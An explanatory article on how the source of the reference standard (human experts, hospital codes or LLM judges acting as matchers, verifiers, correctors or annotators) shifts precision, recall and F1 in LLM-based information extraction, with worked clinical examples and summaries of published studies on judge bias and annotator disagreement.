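# Scoring LLM extraction against a judge model or human experts: how the reference changes precision, recall and F1

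## What do precision, recall and F1 measure in an extraction task?

Information extraction turns free text into structured items, such as the diagnoses in a hospital note or the chemical names in a research paper. Many extraction systems are now large language models (LLMs), which can follow a written instruction without training on labelled examples. To measure how well a system works, evaluators compare its output with a reference standard (or "reference"), which is a set of answers they treat as correct. They usually report the result as precision, recall and F1.

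For most of the field's history, human experts wrote the reference. Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Stage Validation Framework for Trustworthy Large-scale Clinical Information Extraction* that this does not scale to millions of notes, because expert time is expensive and each new task or model needs new labelling. Evaluators therefore increasingly ask a second language model to write the reference or judge the output. The formulas for precision, recall and F1 stay the same, but the scores can change a good deal.

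### A worked example

Take this invented clinical note:

> 72-year-old woman with community-acquired pneumonia. History of type 2 diabetes, hypertension, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease stage 3. No sign of heart failure. Father had colon cancer.

The task is to list the patient's own diagnoses. The correct list has five items: community-acquired pneumonia, type 2 diabetes, hypertension, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease stage 3. It excludes heart failure, because the doctor found no sign of it, and colon cancer, because that was the father's diagnosis. Suppose an extraction system returns four items: type 2 diabetes, hypertension, atrial fibrillation and colon cancer.

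A true positive (TP) is an item that appears in both the output and the reference. There are three here. A false positive (FP) is an extracted item that the reference lacks, in this case colon cancer. A false negative (FN) is a reference item that the system failed to extract, and there are two, the pneumonia and the kidney disease. Precision is the share of extracted items that the reference counts as correct, recall is the share of reference items that the system extracted, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

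- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 3/4 = 0.75
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 3/5 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90/1.35 = 0.67

F1 is hard to inflate by maximising only precision or only recall, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A system that returned forty phrases from the note, including all five diagnoses, would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.125. Their ordinary average is 0.56, while F1 is 0.22.

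### F1 as a measure of agreement

A little algebra gives F1 a simpler form. Write E for the number of extracted items and N for the number of items in the reference, so that precision is TP/E and recall is TP/N. Twice their product is 2TP²/(EN), and their sum is TP(E + N)/(EN). Dividing the first by the second leaves

F1 = 2 × TP / (E + N),

or twice the overlap divided by the combined length of the two lists. For the note above, that is 6/9, again 0.67.

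F1 stays the same if the system's output and the reference are swapped. If the system's four items became the reference and the five correct items became the output under test, precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 and recall would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, but F1 would stay at 0.67. According to *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Dice and Sørensen each introduced the measure in statistical ecology in the 1940s, van Rijsbergen rediscovered it in the 1970s, and the name F1 dates from 1992. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, equates it with both Dice's coefficient and positive specific agreement, a statistic for how often two raters agree on the positive cases.

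*Performance Evaluation of Language Analysers*, from the manual of the text-analysis toolkit GATE, recommends precision, recall and F-measure both for testing an application against a trusted reference and for comparing two human annotators who each decide which passages to mark. *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval* (Hripcsak, 2005) reports that the average F-measure among pairs of experts is numerically identical to their average positive specific agreement.

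An F1 of 0.67 therefore measures how far two lists overlap. It measures the system's quality only if every mismatch is the system's fault. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, also notes that the F1 of a class does not depend on how its errors divide into false positives and false negatives. In the example, three correct items and three mismatches give 0.67 whether the system added three items that are not in the reference or missed three that are. Precision and recall are needed to distinguish the two cases.

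### The missing true negatives

Extraction usually has no fourth count, the true negatives. In a laboratory test that sorts patients into sick and healthy, these are the healthy people correctly classified as healthy. In extraction, they would be the items that neither the system nor the reference marked, but any word or run of words in the note could in principle be an item, so there is no natural way to count them. GATE's manual makes this point about named entities (names of people, places, drugs and the like), where a "non-entity" is not well defined because nobody can say how many words it should contain.

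Without the number of true negatives, some familiar statistics are arbitrary. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, would be 13/16 or 0.81 in the example with ten true negatives, and above 0.99 with a thousand. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, also needs the count. In the example it is 0.54 with ten true negatives, 0.65 with a hundred and 0.665 with a thousand, approaching the F1 score of 0.67. Hripcsak gives the general result that kappa approaches the F-measure as the number of negative cases grows. For extraction, F1 is therefore roughly what a chance-corrected measure would give, because two annotators who mark a few phrases in a long text will rarely mark the same ones by chance.

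Powers lists the neglect of true negatives among the biases of F1, and the criticism is fair for tasks that have negatives. In a fixed checklist (does this note record an alcohol use disorder, yes or no?), a system can correctly answer "no", but F1 does not count those correct answers.

### Averages over notes and classes

There are two common ways to combine results from multiple notes. Micro-averaging pools the counts from all notes and computes the scores once. Macro-averaging computes the scores for each note and averages them. Suppose a second note mentions only asthma and the system correctly returns it. Pooling gives four true positives, five extracted items and six reference items, for a micro F1 of 8/11, or 0.73. The macro F1 is the mean of 0.67 and 1.00, or 0.83. According to the GATE manual, macro-averaging tends to increase the weight of shorter documents.

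Evaluators can also average over item types instead of notes, which gives rare types more weight. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 observations in three classes, 80 of them classified correctly. Micro recall is 80.0%, but macro recall is 74.4% because the system finds half of one class. Micro precision and micro F1 are also 80.0%, because each observation receives exactly one label, so every wrong label is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. An extraction system, however, may return more or fewer items than the reference contains, so its micro precision and micro recall can differ.

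"Macro F1" has two meanings. Some researchers compute F1 for each class and average the results, while others average precision and recall across classes and take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019) proved in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the second figure is never lower than the first and can exceed it by up to 0.5. In their most extreme example, a classifier with near-perfect precision and hardly any recall on one class, and the reverse on the other, scores 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. The two formulas can also rank systems differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, and ask authors to at least say which one they used.

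When a note contains nothing to extract and the system correctly returns nothing, precision and recall are both zero divided by zero, so their values must be set by convention. Opitz and Burst set such scores to 0. Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes*, set F1 to 1, which gives credit for correctly returning nothing and so brings true negatives back into the score at the level of the whole note. The choice has a large effect when most notes are empty. In their test set of 520 notes from US veterans' hospitals, an LLM extracted diagnoses in 11 categories of substance use disorder, and on average only about a tenth of the notes contained a diagnosis in a given category. For hallucinogens, the model's strict F1 was 52.38% on notes that contained a diagnosis, 100% on notes that did not, and 98.08% on all notes together. The last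 figure mainly reflects how well the model recognises that there is nothing to extract.

### Items, tokens and near misses

The examples so far have counted whole items, but some evaluators count tokens (words or pieces of words). If "community-acquired" counts as one word, the five reference diagnoses in the first note contain 13 words and the system's four items contain 8, of which 6 are shared. For the same output, token-level precision is still 0.75, but recall drops from 0.60 to 0.46 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.57. Recall drops because the system missed "chronic kidney disease stage 3", which is one of the five items but five of the 13 words.

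Counting by token makes true negatives countable, since every token outside both lists is one. They would far outnumber the other counts, so evaluators tend to leave them out. *An Emergency Medical Services Clinical Audit System driven by Named Entity Recognition* (2020) reports entity-level scores as well as token-level scores that exclude tokens belonging to no entity.

Scores also depend on how near misses are counted. Under strict matching, an extracted item counts only if it is identical to the reference item. Under relaxed matching, it gets full or partial credit if it overlaps with the reference item or means the same thing. Suppose the system had also returned "chronic kidney disease", without the stage. Strict matching would count this as a false positive and the full phrase as a false negative, so F1 would fall to 0.60, from 0.67 when the system returned no kidney item. Relaxed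 matching with full credit would raise F1 to 0.80.

Published "relaxed" scores are not all calculated the same way. One mode of the entity-level scoring for the emergency-services system counts a prediction of the right type as correct if its words overlap with the reference, so "chronic kidney disease" would score 1. Mahbub and colleagues (2025) calculate relaxed scores from shared tokens, which would give the same phrase a precision of 3/3, a recall of 3/5 and an F1 of 0.75. *DeformAr* (2025), a thesis on named entity recognition in Arabic and English, found that scorer settings alone can mask errors or introduce them, especially in Arabic, where both the predictions and the reference contained inconsistent annotations. Two F1 scores are comparable only if they use the same averaging, counting unit and matching rule, and papers do not always state all three.

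### Where the reference comes from

A person or a model has to produce the reference these scores depend on. It may be one expert, as in the 2025 study, where a single licensed clinical psychologist annotated the veterans' notes. It may also be a panel, as in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), where three medical doctors compared LLM extractions with the source text of hospital discharge summaries and made 13,744 decisions on single items. They judged between 92.2% and 99.8% of items correct, depending on the section of the summary.

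Administrative codes take less work to obtain, because hospitals already record them, but they omit much of what the clinical notes contain. Schwethelm and colleagues extracted ten times as many rows of patient history as the diagnosis codes in the same database contain, partly because the notes cover family history and substance use more broadly. For substance use disorders, Mahbub and colleagues (2026) write that codes miss information in the notes because of restrictive rules for coding uncertain or untreated conditions, gaps in clinicians' expertise, and reluctance to record a stigmatised diagnosis. An evaluator who used such codes as the reference would count many correct extractions as false positives.

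Another language model can also supply the reference. In the 2026 paper, a larger "judge" model assessed cases where the extraction system had found a disorder that the codes did not support. The system's relaxed F1 was 0.80 when the judge's verdicts were used as the reference.

The invented note shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose that the hospital's codes list only the pneumonia, the diabetes and the hypertension. Suppose also that a model-based reference misses the kidney disease and, like the system, wrongly assigns the father's cancer to the patient. The system's four items then receive these scores:

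| Reference | Items in reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list | 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Hospital codes | 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Model-based reference | 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

It is easy to see which scores are wrong in this example, and why, because the correct list is known. In a real evaluation it is unknown. Mahbub and colleagues observe that when a system extracts a disorder missing from the codes, the comparison cannot show whether the model is wrong or the patient's record is under-coded. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, calls a figure computed against an imperfect reference "apparent accuracy" and shows with simulated data that it can be well above or well below the true accuracy. Every published precision, recall or F1 is an apparent score in this sense unless its reference is free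 of error, so part of the score may be due to the reference rather than the system.

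## How does a model produce a reference, and which scores can it support?

"LLM as a judge" can mean at least four jobs. A matcher compares a system's output with answers that humans wrote. A verifier reads the source text and accepts or rejects each extracted item. A corrector also supplies the right answer when it rejects an item. An independent annotator labels the text without seeing the output. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that the judging formats in current use fail in different ways. One project can use several of these formats. For example, Zhang, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, plan to have one model annotate passages about pain in US veterans' notes and a separate model judge whether those passages mean the same as the ones experts marked.

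A verdict on each extracted item is enough to calculate precision, but recall requires a list of everything the system should have extracted, and that list has to come from somewhere other than the system's own output.

In an invented example, a note lists ten drugs with their doses. An extraction system returns eight items, and seven are right. The eighth is "metoprolol 50 mg", where the note has 25 mg. The system leaves out warfarin and insulin. Its true precision is 7/8 (0.88), recall is 7/10 (0.70), and F1 is 14/18 (0.78).

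### The matcher

A matcher takes an extracted value and the human answer, sometimes with a description of the field, and returns whether the two agree. It replaces the string comparison, but the expert still writes the reference. If the expert list for the medication note is complete, an accurate matcher finds seven pairs, which gives the true precision and recall.

The same verdicts can give different scores under different counting rules. *From archive to resource* (2026), which describes metadata extraction from old study reports, counts a wrong value as a false positive, but counts a false negative only when the system returned nothing for a field that has a curated value. By that rule the wrong metoprolol dose counts only as a false positive, so recall is 7/9 instead of 7/10. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for emergency diagnoses, uses a matcher to pair the two lists one to one, then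 divides the number of pairs by the length of each list, which gives a recall of 7/10.

A matcher usually receives only the two values, so every gap or mistake in the human answers affects the score. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, tested three LLMs on data extraction from 58 clinical trials and used one of them, Gemini, as the matcher. They withheld the trial report and the name of the extracting model to keep Gemini from favouring its own output. Gemini labelled each field correct, missing or hallucinated. "Hallucinated" was supposed to mean that the original text did not support the value, but without that text Gemini could only detect that the value differed from the human answer. A correct value that the annotators had overlooked would get the same label as an invented one. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini on 96% of 900 fields, but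 they also compared values with the human answers, so their check would not have exposed errors in those answers.

### The verifier

A verifier receives the source text and the extraction, and accepts or rejects each item. It needs no expert labels, so evaluators can run it on any document. *TextMineX* (2025), for example, scores facts extracted from landmine clearance reports both against a curated dataset and with judge models that have no reference. It then tests whether the two methods rank the extraction models alike.

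For the medication note, an accurate verifier accepts seven of the eight extracted items and rejects the metoprolol dose, so precision is 7/8. Its verdicts can't give a valid recall, because it judges only what the system extracted, and the system missed warfarin and insulin. If an evaluator uses the accepted items as the reference anyway, recall is 7/7 and F1 is 14/15, or 0.93. Because this reference omits everything the system missed, any system with at least one accepted item would get perfect recall, even one that found a single drug out of ten.

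Missed items may account for most of the errors. In the study by Li and colleagues, missing fields made up 19,470 errors, or 87.8% of the total, and a verifier would have caught none of them.

Current models are bad at finding omissions, even when the verifier is asked to look for them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggle to name what is missing even when given both the original and the shortened document. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used clinical notes drafted from transcripts of consultations. They removed a known fact from a note, or added or altered one, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50–0.63 for omissions, where chance is 0.5. Rewording the instructions, taking votes and optimising the prompt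 automatically did not make omission detection usable.

The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. A judge that works this way does more than verify, because it writes its own list of what the note should contain, as an independent annotator does.

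Precision measured with a verifier can also be wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes an "agreeableness bias" in which judge models reliably accept correct outputs but seldom reject wrong ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which judges rejected fewer than 25% of wrong outputs. At that rate, a verifier would accept the wrong metoprolol dose more than three times in four, and each time the system's precision would appear to be 8/8.

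Judges can also be too strict, and evaluators sometimes adjust them. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) uses a judge model to create a "bronze standard". The judge at first rejected so many values that too few remained to compare models meaningfully, so the researchers changed the evaluation settings. They defend the result as a way to compare systems but concede that its absolute accuracy may be limited. Even the comparison is fair only if the judge's errors affect all the systems equally, which is doubtful when one of them is related to the judge.

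### The corrector

A corrector gets the same input as a verifier but replaces the items it rejects. The evaluator combines the accepted items and the replacements into a reference. Mahbub and colleagues did this in their 2026 study of substance use disorders.

In the medication note, the corrector accepts seven items and changes metoprolol 50 mg to 25 mg. Seven of the eight reference items now match the output, so precision and recall are both 7/8. The two must be equal because each extracted item produces exactly one reference item, so both scores divide the same number of matches by the same number of items. Recall therefore adds no information beyond precision. The substance use study left out cases where the system had extracted nothing, and its overall relaxed precision and recall were almost identical, at 0.796 and 0.801. They can differ slightly because the scores count shared tokens,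 and a correction can be longer or shorter than the text it replaces.

If the corrector deletes a wrong item instead of replacing it, the reference shrinks to seven items and recall rises to 7/7, as with a verifier. Omissions are easier to catch in a form with fixed fields than in a free list of diagnoses or drugs, because the judge can see which fields are empty.

References built from a system's output also weaken strict matching. Suppose the system wrote "aspirin 81mg daily" and an expert would have written "aspirin 81 mg". The item would fail strict matching against the expert's list. But if a verifier or corrector accepts it, the system's own wording becomes the reference, so the match is exact. Only items that the verifier or corrector rejects can then lower the system's strict score. A second system tested against the same reference would lose points under strict matching for writing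 "aspirin 81 mg".

### The independent annotator

An independent annotator receives the source text and a definition of the task, and returns its own complete list. A string comparison or a matcher then checks the system's output against that list. If the annotator finds all ten drugs, precision is 7/8 and recall is 7/10, as with the expert list. Of the three jobs that need no human answers, only this one can count the system's omissions in recall.

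Fox and colleagues built such lists for their benchmark. A model extracted facts from each transcript without seeing the note, and three model critics audited the result. On consultations that the researchers had scripted, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had listed. This figure covers only the 27 of 30 extractions that passed the audit, and a scripted consultation may be easier to read than a real one. The model also wrote longer lists than the human authors, so Fox and colleagues had to separate core facts from background before using the lists. If a system finds seven of the facts on either list, its recall is 7/10 against an expert's list of ten but 7/14 against a model's list of fourteen, even if all fourteen facts are true.

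*Beyond Precision* (2026) applies the same idea to long answers written by LLMs. Its pipeline retrieves documents on the question, has a model break them into short independent statements, and scores each statement for importance. With that list, one can measure how much an answer leaves out, as well as how much of it is true.

A model used as an annotator can misapply the task definition and repeat the mistake throughout the dataset. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model labelled diagnoses in both the ground-truth data and text generated by medical language models, and it often counted symptoms as diagnoses. A human annotator reviewed every positive label based on symptoms alone and overturned 118 of 186 in the ground truth (63%) and 890 of 1,084 in the generated text (82%). When the same error occurs on both sides of a comparison, two wrong labels can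 match and count as a true positive.

*Assessing the quality of information extraction* (Seitl, Kovářík and colleagues, 2024) measures recall without an annotator by adding known items to a document. An LLM writes short paragraphs about invented people, products or events, and the evaluators insert them at random places and count how many the system extracts. The resulting recall figure covers only the inserted items. These may well be easier to find than a real fact in the middle of a long sentence, because each has its own paragraph and together they fill 10–30% of the resulting text.

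Expert references can have the same gap as model-based ones if a model decides what the experts see. Zhang and colleagues used an early LLM to choose 600 patient encounters for expert labelling, and acknowledge that figures from this sample describe the selected notes, not the whole population. Encounters in which the LLM overlooked a mention of pain are less likely to reach the experts. For *ABCD-LINK* (2025), a project on links between passages in different documents, human annotators labelled only the links that a retrieval method or model had suggested. True recall can't be calculated from those labels, so the researchers estimated it by labelling every link in about 10% of two datasets (182 links).

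### References from several models

Evaluators can also combine the outputs of several models. A pooled reference keeps every item any model found, usually after a check, while a voted reference keeps the items a majority found.

Suppose three other models read the medication note. All three list the seven drugs that the system got right and the correct metoprolol dose. One also lists warfarin, and none finds the insulin. The pool has nine items and the vote has eight. The table adds both to the earlier results:

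| Source of the reference | Items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert list, with a matcher | 10 | 7/8 | 7/10 | 0.78 |
| Independent annotator | 10 | 7/8 | 7/10 | 0.78 |
| Verifier (accepted items) | 7 | 7/8 | 7/7 | 0.93 |
| Corrector | 8 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |
| Pool of three models | 9 | 7/8 | 7/9 | 0.82 |
| Majority vote of three models | 8 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.88 |

No model in the table accepts a false item or rejects a true one, so precision is correct in every row. Recall still ranges from 0.70 to 1.00 because the references differ in how many of the ten drugs they contain.

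*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) shows the same effect with human annotators. Its data include 20 court judgments for which two people listed the legal issues, and one person's list contained every issue on the other's plus others. Pooling the two lists therefore gives the longer one, and keeping only the issues both people listed gives the shorter one. The LLM's precision was 93.3% against either list, but its recall was 59.6% against the longer list and 75.7% against the shorter.

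*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) pooled the top 100 documents that each search system returned for a query and had a model judge each document once. On two datasets, the resulting ranking of the systems correlated at 0.91 or higher with the ranking from human judgments. On a third dataset, about COVID-19 and judged by specialists, the correlation was 0.64–0.82. A pool can rank systems well and still overstate every system's recall, because the count of relevant documents leaves out those that no system found.

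Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judge models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For nine judges that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole dataset. Related models are worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.944–0.972 within juries of Qwen3 models. By the same formula, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05.

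### Judges that see the output first

Verifiers and correctors are given the system's answer, which can make them more accurate. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, gave a corrector a contract, a list of fields and the values an extraction system had found. The corrector's values matched legal experts' labels in 80.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% for the extraction system. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a candidate answer is easier than finding one.

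But the corrector agreed with the system in 86.3% of cases, so the system scores 13 points higher against the corrector than against the experts. On hard cases the difference is 17 points (78.4% against the corrector and 61.1% against the experts).

These figures also put a lower limit on the errors the two models shared. The system matched the experts in only 73.3% of cases, so in at least 13% of all cases the corrector and the system agreed with each other but not with the experts. That is at least two-thirds of the corrector's errors and almost half of the system's. Some of these may be mistakes in the expert labels, since Han and Jalagam found annotation errors in the same dataset. They report no run in which the corrector worked without seeing the system's values, so it is unclear how much of the overlap came from seeing those values and how much from the difficulty of the contracts.

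In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers labelled quotes with or without suggestions from Llama. Llama's average F1 was 0.44 against the majority labels of workers who saw no suggestions, and 0.79 against the labels of workers who saw them. Llama's suggestions were the same in both cases, so the whole increase came from the change in reference. The task was subjective, which probably left more room for influence than extracting a drug dose would, and a judge model may not react to suggestions as people do.

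### Judges from the same model family

Evaluators often avoid using a model to judge its own output or that of a closely related model. Most of the measurements supporting this practice come from chat answers and code, not extraction. The measurement closest to a verifier's task is in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), where judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. On two benchmarks, a program could determine the correct verdict, for instance by checking whether a text contained no commas. For criteria that an output had failed, the researchers compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly passed output from unrelated models.

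Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass their own failed outputs than those of other models. On the coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to do so, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio is based on few errors. On the instruction-following benchmark, the effect was statistically significant for only two of twelve judges. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

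Family preference is difficult to measure because a judge may favour models from its own family when their answers are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four, in 9,312 judgments. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge, every family received more support from its own judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

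Familiarity may explain part of this. Judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family, and controlling for that difference reduced the measured effect by 61%. The effect may be smaller for a verifier, because these judges chose between two answers, and Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference in that format than in yes-or-no verdicts.

Hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. Newer models show the bias too. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found modest leniency towards models of the same family among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

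Judge models do not all favour their own output or that of related models. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it, and three were close to neutral. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a related judge inflates a score, or correct the score by subtracting a standard amount.

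A judge from another family is still the safer choice, and Mahbub and colleagues chose one with a different architecture for this reason, but its errors may not be independent of the extraction model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

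Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the truth when scoring the others, as if it were an independent annotator. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because shared wrong answers counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of model and judge against labelled data, since the size of the error depends on both.

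## How reliable are human annotations as the reference?

A human reference can be one person's labels, the items that two people agree on, a majority vote, or an older set of labels that someone has corrected. This choice can change a system's F1 by more than 20 points, even when the same people label the same texts.

### One output, two raters

Sturm, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature*, used GPT-4o to find cohorts, which are named groups of participants whose data other researchers can reuse. The model read titles and abstracts of biomedical papers and extracted the names of cohorts that might suit a study of the genetics of youth aggression. To check the results, two raters independently labelled 199 randomly chosen abstracts, using the same instructions as the model. They recorded only whether each abstract contained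 at least one relevant cohort, so the scores are calculated per abstract and don't fall if GPT-4o extracts the wrong name from an abstract that contains a relevant cohort.

The first rater marked 30 abstracts and the second 45, with 26 in common. Scoring one rater against the other gives an F1 of 2 × 26/75, or 0.693. GPT-4o extracted names from 26 abstracts. Each rater had marked 23 of these, so its precision was 0.885 against either. Its recall was 23/30 (0.767) against the first rater but 23/45 (0.511) against the second, which gives F1 scores of 0.821 and 0.648.

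The 17-point gap comes entirely from the second rater's longer list. That rater may not have been careless, since Sturm and colleagues write that the task involves subjective judgements about borderline resources and ambiguous acronyms. Most of the abstracts that GPT-4o missed were at the edge of the topic or outside it, such as studies of adults, and the raters tended to accept any study name they saw in them.

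The main result uses only the 176 abstracts on which the two raters agreed. The table shows this reference and four others that can be made from the same raters' labels. The first three rows are published, and the last two are calculated from the counts.

| Reference | Positive abstracts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 30 of 199 | 0.885 | 0.767 | 0.821 |
| Second rater | 45 of 199 | 0.885 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
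| Both raters, disputed abstracts removed | 26 of 176 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 0.870 |
| Both raters, disputed abstracts count as negative | 26 of 199 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Either rater | 49 of 199 | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.693 |

The third reference gives the highest score in the table because it leaves out the 23 abstracts that people found hard, although Sturm and colleagues call it conservative. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, warns in its guidance on diagnostic studies that leaving out difficult cases overstates how well a test performs in use. The sample is also small, with 30 positive abstracts, so each one changes recall by more than three percentage points.

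### Is agreement between people a ceiling?

Researchers often treat the score between two annotators as the highest score a system can reach. For example, in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early study of marking simple noun phrases, seven annotators scored between 83.86 and 92.92 out of 100 against the official labels. The paper describes these scores as effectively an upper bound for any system trained on the annotators' data. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reject the general claim based on simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

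A system can agree with each human annotator more than the annotators agree with each other. Suppose a note contains ten diagnoses. Annotator A misses the first two and annotator B misses the last two, and neither adds anything false. Each list has eight items and they share six, so the F1 between the annotators is 12/16, or 0.75. A system that finds all ten diagnoses matches eight items on each list, for an F1 of 16/18, or 0.89. It scores higher because A and B missed different diagnoses and the system missed none. To score 1.00 against either annotator, it would have to reproduce that annotator's list exactly, including the omissions.

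This also happens with real data. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) had people highlight the shortest passages that supported a claim in 186 Czech and Slovak texts. Two sets of human highlights had a token-level F1 of 0.48 against each other. Against one of those sets, Qwen3 14B scored 0.56 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.55. The model scores exclude texts where the model failed to copy a passage word for word, and those texts may have been harder than average. The annotators also used a different highlighting tool for each set, and every model agreed better with the same set, so some of the disagreement between the people may come from the software.

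Systems can also score far below human annotators. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for named entities, human annotators reach an average F1 of 0.741 against each other, and the best of three LLMs reaches 0.497. Part of that gap comes from different interpretations of the task. In one English dataset, people marked 682 entities and a GPT model marked 1,262, apparently including generic references to organisations. Even if the model had found all 682 of those entities, its F1 could not have exceeded 2 × 682/1,944, or 0.70. In Hebrew and Korean, the same models marked 30–60% fewer entities than people.

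The rate at which annotators agree limits how accurate they can be on average. The two cohort raters gave different answers on 23 of 199 yes-or-no questions, and exactly one of them was right each time. Even if all their other answers were correct, their average accuracy could not be above 94.2%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a similar bound for any number of annotators, assuming that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. A system can be more accurate than the bound, because the calculation doesn't use the system's answers.

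Disagreement between two raters also limits how well one output can match both. In the cohort study, returning every abstract that either rater marked would have given the highest possible average score. That output would have scored 0.76 against the first rater and 0.96 against the second, an average of about 0.86. GPT-4o averaged 0.73. The maximum of 0.86 is well above the 0.69 the raters scored against each other.

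Some evaluators compare individual annotators with the group's pooled answer instead of with each other. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses this approach to estimate the highest correlation a model can achieve, by repeatedly drawing one person's answers at random and correlating them with the pooled answers. It warns that a model may exceed these estimates.

A system can match the human score without being as good as a person. In the example with ten diagnoses, a system that returned six of A's items and two invented diagnoses would have an F1 of 0.75 against A, the same as annotator B, who invented nothing. Sturm and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o performed within the range of human agreement, and 0.821 and 0.648 lie on either side of 0.693. But if the second rater's broad reading is right, GPT-4o missed almost half of the relevant abstracts.

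Low agreement between annotators may simply mean that they did the work badly. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions written by an LLM. Only 24% of the workers passed two attention checks, even though passing earned a bonus. When the company's own experts reviewed a sample of the marked passages, slightly over half contained no error. Two groups of workers had an F1 of 0.28–0.34 against each other when any overlap counted as a match, and 0.11–0.20 when the error type also had to match. Under the stricter rule, GPT-4o scored 0.15 against one group on the shorter descriptions, while the two groups scored 0.11 against each other. GPT-4o's higher score is little evidence of accuracy, because so many of the human labels are wrong.

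### Errors in published labels

Better-organised datasets also contain plain mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for them in four datasets of texts labelled by whether they are consistent with a source. A verifier makes much the same judgement about an extracted item. In one example, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the dataset labelled "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent.

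The researchers sampled 160 examples from each dataset and combined the answers of four models: GPT-4, PaLM 2, and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. All four are now well behind current models. When the combined answer differed from the original label, two of the paper's authors acted as experts and judged the example without seeing either answer. The two agreed with each other on 75.7% of examples at first and on 93.2% after discussion.

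| Dataset | Type of text | Models disagreed with label | Experts found label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In total, the models disagreed with 182 of the 640 labels, and the experts sided with the models on 84 of them. Almost half of the apparent model errors were therefore label errors.

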